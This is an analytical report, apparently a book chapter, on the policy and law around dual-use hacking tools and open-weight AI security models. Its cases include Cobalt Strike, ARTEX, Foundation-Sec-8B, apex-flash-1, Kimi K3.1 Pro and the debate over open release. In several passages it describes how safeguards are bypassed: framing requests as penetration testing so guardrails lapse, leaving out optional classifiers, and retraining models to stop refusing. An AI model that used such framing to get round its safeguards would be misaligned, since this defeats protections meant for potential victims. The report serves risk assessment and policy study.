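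Fortra has a commercial interest in the 80% figure, and its announcement doesn't give the counts behind it. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* also attributes the figure to Fortra, so it isn't independent confirmation. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* still found Cobalt Strike dominant among the offensive tools on malicious servers in 2025. The two findings could both be true if Cobalt Strike's lead was very large before the drop, or if the two companies counted different things.

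By 2026 attackers had also found a substitute. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) reports that Sliver overtook Cobalt Strike as the most common family among the control servers it observed, after growing by 58%. Sliver is a similar tool, but free and open source, so there is no licence to crack or buyer to vet. Some attackers had probably just switched from Cobalt Strike to Sliver. The total number of control servers fell by 30% over the same period, so the crackdown may still have reduced the harm. However, Spamhaus counts many kinds of malware, and the fall could have other causes.

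Cybersecurity Dive notes that security teams who find Cobalt Strike on their company's network can struggle to tell whether it belongs to a criminal or to a tester the company has hired. But they can phone the tester, so they can check an authorisation much more easily than an outside developer can.

### Who gains more from public tools?

Security professionals have never agreed on whether publishing attack tools does more good than harm. According to Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, people who work in defence tend to oppose free publication because it gives attackers tools they would otherwise have to pay to develop, while supporters reply that public tools educate defenders, keep penetration testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed profession. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) adds that defenders can use the tools to prepare for newly discovered techniques.

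The disagreement over publication is partly about what attackers would do without the published tools. A state intelligence agency would build its own, so a free tool saves it some money. A small criminal group might never manage to build one. The argument against publication is therefore strongest when the attackers are criminals, who have caused much of the harm to hospitals.

Sharing a tool also makes attackers easier to detect. Suppose 50 groups each need a program for controlling infected computers, and each would have to spend $100,000 to write one. A free release saves them $5 million in total, but a defender who learns to recognise the free program can then detect all 50 groups without studying 50 different programs. Whether the release helps attackers overall depends on how quickly defenders learn to recognise the program and how many of the 50 groups would have given up without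 it.

#### Litvak's map

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, complained that neither camp had much evidence, and set out to collect some. He compiled the code of public offensive tools in many different ways to find the patterns each tool might leave in a finished program, then searched for those patterns in Intezer's malware database.

The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) says the study covered 80 projects, plus 29 script-based tools that Litvak assessed using other companies' reports. Attackers most often reused libraries for memory injection, which hides malicious code inside another program's memory. Remote access tools, which let an attacker operate a victim's computer, were also popular.

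Litvak sorted the users into three groups. The least skilled pasted in code they hardly understood and often forgot to remove incriminating traces. Most of the middle group were cybercriminals who understood the tools and adapted them. The most skilled, often working for governments, built public code into their own toolsets or used it sparingly.

Besides saving money, public tools can help a state group avoid being identified. Turla, which researchers associate with Russia, used Metasploit for its first entry into a network. If the attempt failed, defenders found only traces of a tool that anybody could have used, and Turla could leave without revealing itself. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded in a report with other governments that even the most sophisticated groups use common public tools.

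Reusing public tools also exposed some attackers. Litvak showed that defenders can write detection rules from a public tool's compiled code, which is harder to disguise than the text inside a program. In June 2020, Intezer searched for programs that used one memory injection library and found many samples from Lazarus, a North Korean group, that antivirus programs had almost entirely missed.

The study is solid evidence that attackers of every kind reuse public tools. Litvak acknowledged that he had no comparable data on the benefits, so it can't show that attackers gain more than defenders do. It also doesn't show what the groups would have done without the tools. The database contains only detected malware, so it probably overrepresents careless copiers, who are easier to catch.

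Litvak was undecided about publishing attack tools. He had the most doubts about remote access tools and frameworks like Cobalt Strike, which provide everything an intruder needs in one package. Distinguishing between tools in this way is more useful than being for or against publication in general, because a short demonstration that a flaw exists usually leaves an attacker with much more work to do than a complete framework does.

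### How the law treats tools that serve both sides

Lawmakers have had to decide when making or sharing such a tool is a crime. They could not ban programs that can break into computers without also banning penetration testing.

#### Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act

The UK's answer is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006. It covers any "article", including a program or data in electronic form, and creates three kinds of offence:

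- making, adapting or supplying an article while intending it to be used in a computer crime
- supplying an article while believing that it is likely to be used in one
- obtaining an article in order to commit such a crime, or to supply it for one

Under this section, whether downloading Metasploit is legal therefore depends on what the person intends to do with it. A student who wants to test her own laptop commits no offence, but an intruder who wants to break into a hospital commits one as soon as he obtains the file.

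The second offence worried security researchers because someone can commit it without wanting to cause harm. Anyone who publishes a popular attack tool knows that somebody will probably misuse it. Under guidance for England and Wales, prosecutors should therefore consider whether the tool's author developed it solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. Metasploit and Cobalt Strike pass these tests easily, but a new tool with no established users might not, even if its author is honest.

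In 2018, a British court gave a two-year prison sentence to a man who had run a website where customers could check whether antivirus programs would detect a file. He also sold software for disguising malware. Penetration testers sometimes need to do both, but he had been supplying criminals and pleaded guilty.

A court can establish intent because it rules after the event, when police have had time to seize computers, read messages and follow payments, and the accused has had a chance to answer. A classifier has to decide within seconds, usually with only the conversation as evidence. Section 3A shows that intent can be used to separate attackers from defenders, but only by an institution that can investigate.

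Legislators wrote the section for tools, and it is unclear how it would apply to an AI model. Downloadable weights are data in electronic form, so publishing them could count as supplying an article. A developer who hosts a model keeps the weights and supplies only its answers, though an answer that contains an exploit might be an article. In either case, a developer whose model has many lawful users would probably have the same protection as Rapid7.

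#### The Wassenaar rules

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some 40 countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software", which broadly means software that evades a computer's defences to take data from it or change how it runs. They were responding to reports that Western companies had sold spying tools to repressive governments.

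The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also controlled the technology for developing it, which includes technical knowledge. Security researchers saw a problem with this, because an explanation of how to exploit a flaw is also knowledge about developing intrusion software. A researcher in Texas might have needed an export licence to report a flaw to a company in Germany. When the US government proposed its version of the rules in 2015, Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands of licences. The government withdrew the proposal and went back to negotiate.

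In December 2017, the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. They defined both by recipient and purpose. A researcher may share details of a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, in order to get it fixed. Incident responders may exchange the information they need with the people dealing with the attack. The same exploit is still controlled if the researcher sells it to a foreign spy agency.

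This rule depends on where the information is going, so nobody has to decide how dangerous the text is. The AI developers' programmes for verified defenders follow a similar principle. The 2026 directive on Fable 5 depended on the user's nationality instead.

The Wassenaar controls also exempt software that is freely available to the public. Metasploit's free version can therefore be exported without a licence, while a comparable commercial product may need one. With this exemption, the controls make more sense as a limit on companies that sell to governments than as a way to keep attack tools from criminals, since export officials can refuse a company a licence but cannot stop a public download.

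### From fixed tools to AI models

The first difference is that people can know less about a model before its release than about these tools. CERT/CC could examine a test version of SATAN and describe it in an advisory. Anyone worried about Metasploit can read its list of exploits and patch the flaws, but nobody can write such a list for a model. The good outcome with SATAN, which checked for known weaknesses, is therefore a poor guide to a model that finds unknown ones.

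Models also weaken the best argument for public attack tools, which is that defenders can learn to recognise them, because a model can write a different program for every target. Courtney could look for SATAN because every copy behaved in much the same way, and Litvak's detection rules work because attackers reuse the same code.

#### What ARTEX changed

ARTEX, a free framework for AI-driven penetration testing, is somewhere between a fixed tool and a model. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the user supplies a target and an objective, one AI agent divides the objective into tasks, and other agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or another developer.

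ARTEX provides for free the kind of framework that the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had to build itself. Anthropic's Jacob Klein called building that framework the hardest part of the group's operation.

ARTEX's attacks are hard to recognise from lists of known files and addresses. It runs on the attacker's server, so the victim's computers contain no ARTEX program to find, and agents can replace a blocked internet address within minutes. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026), Italy's response team has seen agents in recent campaigns write malicious code during the attack to get past a computer's defences.

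Defenders can still detect the agents by their behaviour, which is more stable than their code. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the example of login attempts exactly one second apart, a sign that carries over from one version to the next. Courtney worked on the same principle in 1995. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI notice that describes ARTEX as noisy enough to set off alarms. But speed is now the difficulty. Some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours, so an alarm left unread overnight is of little use.

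#### Supplying the missing skill

Metasploit's users still have to decide which exploit to try and what to do after they gain access, and Litvak's least skilled group often got these decisions wrong. A model can make them for the user. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, and Italy's response team came to a similar conclusion.

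These are investigators' judgements, and nobody seems to have measured how much ARTEX improves a novice's results. Some of its best-documented users were not novices. *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) reports that a group with links to China used it in a campaign against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. The group installed a separate backdoor called BloodAlchemy at about nine of those organisations. ARTEX probably helped attackers like these by letting them handle more targets.

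A model can also supply security skills that many defenders lack. A small hospital that could never have hired a penetration tester might use an AI one. But it would still need someone to fix the weaknesses the AI found, while an attacker needs only one that nobody has fixed.

#### Withdrawing a tool

On 8 October 2026, Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes the developer's statement that malicious use was "entirely counter to my original intent". That would be a good answer to the first offence under section 3A. People in the UK who kept distributing copies after the FBI's warning might find it harder to deny that they believed criminals were likely to use them.

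The withdrawal came too late. Intezer, the company where Litvak did his study, counted the ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November.

| | ARTEX control panels |
|---|---|
| First seen before the withdrawal | 831 |
| First seen after it | 7,596 |
| New per week in August | Fewer than 10 |
| New per week after the withdrawal | 900 to 1,300 |

An English translation appeared on GitHub the day the original was withdrawn, and by 24 November there were more than 6,900 copies. The espionage campaign that Jones describes began on 17 October, nine days after the withdrawal.

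These figures don't show that the withdrawal caused the spread. News of the attacks would have attracted users anyway, and the tool was only three months old. Intezer also counted a panel twice if it moved to a new address, and many panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. Still, the withdrawal didn't stop the spread. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, removed a similar tool called CyberStrikeAI in November after attackers misused it, and independent copies of that tool also remained available.

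Fortra had more success with Cobalt Strike, but that took two years, a court order and police from several countries. Vetting should work better for a hosted AI model than it did for Cobalt Strike, because users never receive a copy they could crack and the company can close an attacker's account.

That advantage lasts only while attackers want to use the hosted model. ARTEX works with Claude and GPT, but DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in the attackers' installations that researchers have examined. The FBI says this is because they are capable and cheap, and have no noticeable guardrails when the user describes the work as penetration testing.

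## Security models released as open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights is in much the same position as Autumn-27 was with ARTEX, because withdrawing the original changes little once people have copies. Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer therefore has most of its control before release, when it chooses what the model learns, how to test it and whether to publish it.

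### Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B and its optional filter

Cisco's Foundation AI team publishes its models on Hugging Face under the name fdtn-ai. It followed the original Foundation-Sec-8B with a chat version in August 2025 and, in January 2026, a version that reasons before it answers. On the newer model's page, fdtn-ai's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning*, Cisco recommends it for sorting alerts, writing up cases, simulating attacks, ranking vulnerabilities and checking that systems are configured properly. Cisco expects organisations to run it on their own machines, so that sensitive data stays there.

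The model is useful but not especially powerful. It identified the root cause of a reported vulnerability in 75.3% of cases, compared with 53.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 67.2% for GPT-5-Nano, a small hosted model from OpenAI. It matched GPT-5-Nano on a multiple-choice security quiz and scored slightly lower on a test of reasoning about attackers' techniques. It can't scan a network by itself. Its training data ends in April 2025, so it may lack information about newer flaws.

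Cisco's rules of use are hard to apply. Cisco suggests using the model to generate attack plans for red teams, who imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences. But it prohibits attack plans that target specific organisations, and a red team's target is always a specific organisation. Cisco presumably means organisations that haven't agreed to the test, but the model has no way to check whether they have. Cisco acknowledges that it "cannot verify the identity or intentions of users".

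Rules like these are also hard to enforce once people have the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, gives the example of Meta's Llama models. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes.

Cisco measured the model's safety with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests of many kinds. The reasoning model responded safely to 93.00% of requests on its own and 98.25% with Llama Guard, a separate classifier from Meta. The earlier chat version scored 91.98% alone and 99.25% with the classifier, according to fdtn-ai's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*. Cisco recommends using the classifier with both models.

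Whoever runs the model decides whether to install Llama Guard. A hospital that offers the model to 200 employees has good reason to install it, because the classifier may stop an employee from misusing the model. An attacker who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. The 98.25% figure is therefore relevant to the hospital, while the attacker starts from 93.00% and can lower it further with training.

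HarmBench also measures little about security work in particular. Its requests are meant to be harmful, so the scores don't measure how often the model refuses legitimate defenders. The two versions' scores aren't comparable either, because the ordinary Llama model scored 72.43% in one comparison and 62.75% in the other. Cisco apparently changed how it ran the test.

These weaknesses probably don't matter much for Foundation-Sec-8B, because an attacker could get similar help from many other models. Cisco was more careful with Antares, a family of small models for locating vulnerabilities in code. It released the family with open weights but held back the most capable version, Antares 3B, which it considers close to frontier models at this task and plans to give to customers who need it. Antares 3B has fewer than half as many parameters as Foundation-Sec-8B and runs on a single graphics processor,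 so a model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it would be to release.

### Cantina's apex-flash-1

In October 2026 the security company Cantina, working with Yeta Labs, released apex-flash-1, a much larger model for finding vulnerabilities. Le Fil IA's *Un modèle ouvert peut-il faire de la recherche en sécurité ?* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote for a French news site, describes it as a further-trained version of GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Cantina chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model for any purpose. HD Moore made a similar choice with Metasploit.

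The model has 321 billion parameters and uses about 18 billion at a time. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up roughly 320 gigabytes, far too much for a laptop. This excludes some casual users, but a company or criminal group can rent a suitable server.

Cantina trained the model by reinforcement learning on 150 tasks from 50 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability appeared in three variants. In two of them the model could read the source code, and one of those two gave it more guidance. In the third it could only probe the program from outside. In 72% of the cases the program got permissions or identity wrong, for example by letting one customer read another's invoices. Another 18% were errors in accounting or numerical precision.

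Finding a flaw of this kind can be most of the attack. An attacker who finds the invoice flaw may only need to send the request that the program should have rejected, while someone who can crash the program using the PHP flaw in CyberDualEval's example still has a lot of work to do before they control the server. A guardrail that allowed analysis and blocked exploits would therefore achieve less against flaws like the invoice one, even on a hosted model.

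The developers tested apex-flash-1 on 60 tasks from 20 vulnerabilities that they had kept out of the training.

| Model | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| apex-flash-1 | 40 | $2.38 | $0.06 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 36 | $4.56 | $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 43 | $74.68 | $1.74 |

The model solved four more tasks than GLM-5.3-Flash, but that could easily be chance, especially since the 60 tasks come from only 20 vulnerabilities. Its low cost, about a thirtieth of Opus 5's, is more impressive. At that price, a small company could check all its code instead of only the most important parts, and an attacker could check many more targets.

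Compared with having no open models for finding flaws, apex-flash-1 helps attackers a lot. But anyone could already download GLM-5.3-Flash, and apex-flash-1 solves perhaps a few more tasks than that model at half the cost. On that comparison, Z.ai's decision to publish the GLM-5.3 family mattered far more than Cantina's decision to release apex-flash-1.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. That is enough time to test a model, but too little to fix many of the flaws it finds. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai presented the release as an "open shield" for defenders. The company said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

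In June, after the US government restricted Fable 5, Cantina's chief executive, Hari Mulackal, argued that software companies can control only how fast they fix their flaws. Cantina published his argument four months before apex-flash-1, so it wasn't a defense of that release, but it is consistent with the view that defenders should have cheap models if attackers will get capable ones anyway. However, a cheap model that finds flaws helps only companies that can also fix them.

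### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried to limit its model's hacking ability, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model refusing requests. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a general model, made by training the earlier Kimi K3 much further.

During that training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's broad initial training and its final tuning. Moonshot removed the security tasks and material for the open release but kept the general programming tasks.

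Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choice with the usual defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other models for comparison.

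| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts took away 9.5 points, about a sixth of what the new training had added. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

Even the 9.5-point drop may be partly chance. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, of which the models solved 19, 18, 17 and 7, though a test of 42 or 63 tasks would also fit. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the cuts.

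Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking. It justifies releasing a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that the model still trails closed models released at least three months earlier. Moonshot also expects open access to help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and thinks these abilities should spread gradually.

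Open models such as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash are a more relevant comparison than closed models for judging what attackers gain. Fable 5.2 may be better at writing exploits, but Anthropic blocks the public from using it for that and can ban an attacker's account. On Moonshot's test, the uncut version of its model would have been the best open model of the three, and the released version was slightly worse than DeepSeek's. The cuts therefore did roughly what Moonshot wanted, though the margin may be a single task.

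### What filtering can and cannot remove

Filtering the training data keeps a model from memorizing known exploits and from improving through thousands of attempts at exploit tasks. But writing an exploit also depends on general skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, running a program, working out why it failed and trying something else. Moonshot kept the training that teaches these skills, because without it Kimi K3.1 Pro would be bad at programming.

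Attackers and defenders also need much of the same knowledge. Suppose a program can write outside the memory it has reserved. A maintainer needs to know which input causes the error, how much memory it overwrites and what is stored there to fix the bug and judge how urgent the fix is. An attacker needs the same three facts and then has to decide what to overwrite. A filter could remove examples of that last step from the training data, but a model that understands the rest may work it out.

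Users can also put back what the filter removed, most simply by pasting it into the request. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several books on writing exploits as well as the target's code. Moonshot's test already supplied the code and a hint, so the model needed very little information about the flaw from its training.

Another way is to train the model further. Cantina needed only 150 tasks to specialise apex-flash-1, although the gain was small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost nine times as many as apex-flash-1, so retraining it would be expensive for a criminal group but probably not for a government.

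Moonshot's filter was also limited because it was applied after Kimi K3's initial training. Kimi K3.1 Pro inherited whatever Kimi K3 had learned in that training, and Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. A developer that filtered the data from the beginning might remove more of this ability.

Filtering training data should work best on specialised facts that ordinary programming doesn't teach, such as how a particular make of power station controller behaves. Someone could still find the facts elsewhere, but the model wouldn't supply them unprompted. Filtering will probably always work less well at preventing a model from finding flaws in ordinary software, because that mostly requires understanding code.

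The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's training data may have been filtered by accident. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would have contained little about hacking, which might explain why Kimi K3 was much worse at it than at general tasks. If so, Anthropic's guardrails also limited the hacking ability of a competitor's open model, though the higher scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the effect didn't last.

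It is unclear how much the filter reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's usefulness to defenders, because the comparison Maier describes covers only exploit writing, not repairing code or analysing malware. If the model lost as much skill at those tasks as at writing exploits, the filter did little to favour defence.

### Judging marginal uplift before release

A developer that can't take a model back needs to estimate its marginal uplift before anyone has misused it. The best-known framework for this comes from a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They describe six steps:

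1. Name a specific threat, such as criminals using the model to break into hospitals.
2. Estimate how serious the threat already is without the model.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Collect evidence of how much the model adds to the threat.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added part.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) points out that such comparisons need an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. Moonshot, for example, chose closed models as its baseline.

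#### Testing the worst case

Attackers can modify an open-weight model, so safety testing has to cover modified versions as well as the released one. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a capable attacker might. The retrained copy still did worse overall than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level of risk in both fields.

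Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the hosted model on one test of practical biology lab knowledge, and that OpenAI's researchers concluded the release could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because other open models were already about as good.

This kind of test is much more informative than a refusal score because it assumes that the refusals are gone. It still falls short of a worst case, because OpenAI could use only the training methods and tools available in 2025, while attackers can apply any later invention to the same weights. For example, a user could connect gpt-oss-120b to a framework like ARTEX, which appeared nearly a year after the model.

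#### Profiling the attacker

Zhang argues that developers often don't say who they think the attacker is. A developer might test a model with experts and find that it helps them very little, but that result doesn't show how much it would help beginners. Zhang proposes that developers write down a profile of the attacker before the test, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial, so that they can't pick the most reassuring attacker afterwards. The profile would cover six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

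For hacking, the attacker's profile can change the result. A teenager with a laptop and a free weekend can run Foundation-Sec-8B but not Kimi K3.1 Pro. A criminal group with $50,000 can rent servers to run either model and has months to learn to use it. An intelligence agency can probably find flaws without either model, but might use a large one to attack more targets at once.

Zhang's profiles don't specify how much risk a developer should accept, and he leaves that question for later work. He quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

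#### A government test before release

Outsiders can do some of this work before a model's weights are released. The UK and US AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, when Moonshot had made Kimi K3 available as a hosted model and planned to release the weights within four days.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills. It never ran code of its own choice on the target, which the best closed models did on about 20 of 41 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network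 would usually be harder to attack.

Kimi K3's guardrails did not stop it from attempting any of this. For an open-weight release, that failure matters less than the model's scores, which were moderately higher than those of the best other open model.

Kimi K3 completely solved none of the 41 Chrome tasks but a third of those in Moonshot's later test, so Moonshot's test was probably easier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% on that test therefore doesn't mean that it could break into 81% of programs.

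#### Two models, two answers

Applying Kapoor's steps to a small assistant and to a frontier model for finding vulnerabilities gives very different answers.

| Question | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | A frontier vulnerability finder |
|---|---|---|
| Main threat | A beginner gets explanations and simple plans | A criminal group finds unknown flaws and exploits them |
| What attackers can use already | Search engines, textbooks, many other small models | Older open models, or hosted models with guardrails and monitoring |
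| Existing defences | Installing patches, ordinary alarms | Weak, because no patch exists for an unknown flaw |
| Evidence of added capability | Level with a small hosted model on most tests | Possibly large, and different for each target |
| Defending against the added part | Little to defend against | Requires many repairs, quickly |
| Main uncertainty | Low: better models already exist | High: methods improve after release |

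The case for releasing Foundation-Sec-8B is strong, even though its guardrails are easy to remove, because it gives defenders a private assistant and offers attackers almost nothing.

The risk of releasing a frontier model as open weights depends mostly on when the developer does it. If no other open model is nearly as good, the release gives every attacker a new ability at once, and defenders may have thousands of flaws to repair. The release adds little risk if three similar models are already available, but only because attackers could do the same damage without it.

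### The dispute over releasing capable models

Most people on both sides accept that a determined attacker can get around the guardrails on open-weight models. They disagree about whether defenders or attackers will make better use of the models, and about how much it matters that nobody can recall them after release.

#### Saxe's case for wide release

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who specialises in AI, argues for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He writes that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack and can check it with AI before releasing it. In his view, a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so it gains less from AI than defenders do, who are losing and have a strong reason to adopt it.

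These are good reasons to expect defenders to gain in the long run. They are less convincing for a small hospital, which doesn't share in defenders' combined computing power and can't check the software it buys. The attackers Saxe describes are also skilled teams, who have much less to gain from open-weight models than the beginners who worried the FBI in the ARTEX case.

Zhang is more pessimistic. He points out that an attacker needs only one success while defenders have to guard against every attack, and that defenders can't fully trust AI tools that still make mistakes. He also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

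Saxe wants wide access to hosted models, combined with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He defends open weights on different grounds. He concedes that stronger open models would give attackers more capability where no one can monitor its use, but he thinks the alternative is worse. If American companies stop releasing competitive open models, he argues, the rest of the world will use Chinese ones, and models under the indirect control of the Chinese government will be running commands on everyone's servers.

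The risk he describes is real, since it is hard to prove that a set of weights contains no hidden behaviour. It is a reason for American companies to release good general models, but not necessarily good hacking models. They could remove the security material first, as Moonshot did. Moonshot's results suggest that this would only partly work, so a country that wants to offer the best open programming model may have to accept that the model will also be good at hacking.

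Saxe also considers restriction hopeless, because it would require the United States and China to cooperate more than they have on other issues. But a delay of several months can still be valuable if defenders use it.

#### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, wrote in early October 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos as open weights in April. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable. More than a month after Z.ai published its weights, there was little public sign that much had changed.

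The disclosure of the PHP flaws and several other serious incidents followed, and some people called these events "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but admitted that he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, industry-wide change in how companies work with software. He also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had discussed the risks reasonably.

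Lambert mentions an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. He points out that an attacker who finds such an exploit must still get people to visit the site. Criminals have had a lot of practice at that, however, and for many of them the exploit was the part they couldn't do.

The events of October are weaker evidence than they seem for either side. Nobody has shown that open models caused the incidents. The firm that turned the PHP flaws into working exploits was a defender, and it may have used a hosted model. A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release doesn't show much either, because attackers need time to adopt a new model and some break-ins go undetected for months.

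The release of GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect guide to what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, selected defenders had been using Mythos for more than four months. Mozilla, for example, had repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox. If Anthropic had lost control of Mythos on the first day, attackers would have had the same model before any of those repairs. The restrictions that Lambert thought were unnecessary may partly explain the relative calm after GLM-5.3's release.

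#### The case for caution

Because a developer can't recall a model's weights, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose a tiered approach in which developers release a model openly only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively reduced. They warn against waiting for proof of harm, since by then it would be too late to act on that model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took a similar view of GLM-5.3 in August, warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells access to hosted models, so it also has a commercial reason to worry about free ones.

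Irreversibility matters even to someone who expects a release to do good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model's weights has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 20% chance of doing harm of 30.

value of releasing now = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

The release looks worthwhile. But suppose the developer could instead host the model for six months and learn whether releasing the weights would be beneficial or harmful. The delay reduces the benefit by 2, but the developer never releases the weights if they would do harm.

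value of waiting = 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4

Waiting is better, because a developer can open a hosted model later but can't close an open one.

This result depends on two assumptions that Saxe would probably reject. The first is that the developer learns something by waiting. Attackers who avoid hosted models won't reveal how they would use the weights, although the developer can still learn how quickly defenders fix the flaws the model finds. The second is that nobody else releases a similar model in the meantime. If a competitor does, the harm of 30 happens anyway, and the developer has only delayed the benefit of its own release.

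If Krueger is right that tests can't show a system to be safe, a strict version of the tiered approach might never allow the release of a capable model. Developers would have to settle for evidence that a model adds little to what is already available, and each release makes that standard easier to meet.

The irreversibility of an open release also helps defenders, because no government or company can take away a model that a hospital has already downloaded. The US government's directive cut off all of Fable 5's users in one evening. Hugging Face could finish its investigation with GLM-5.2 partly because nobody else controlled its copy. Delaying an open release by six months also delays this benefit, which matters most to organisations that don't qualify for verified access.
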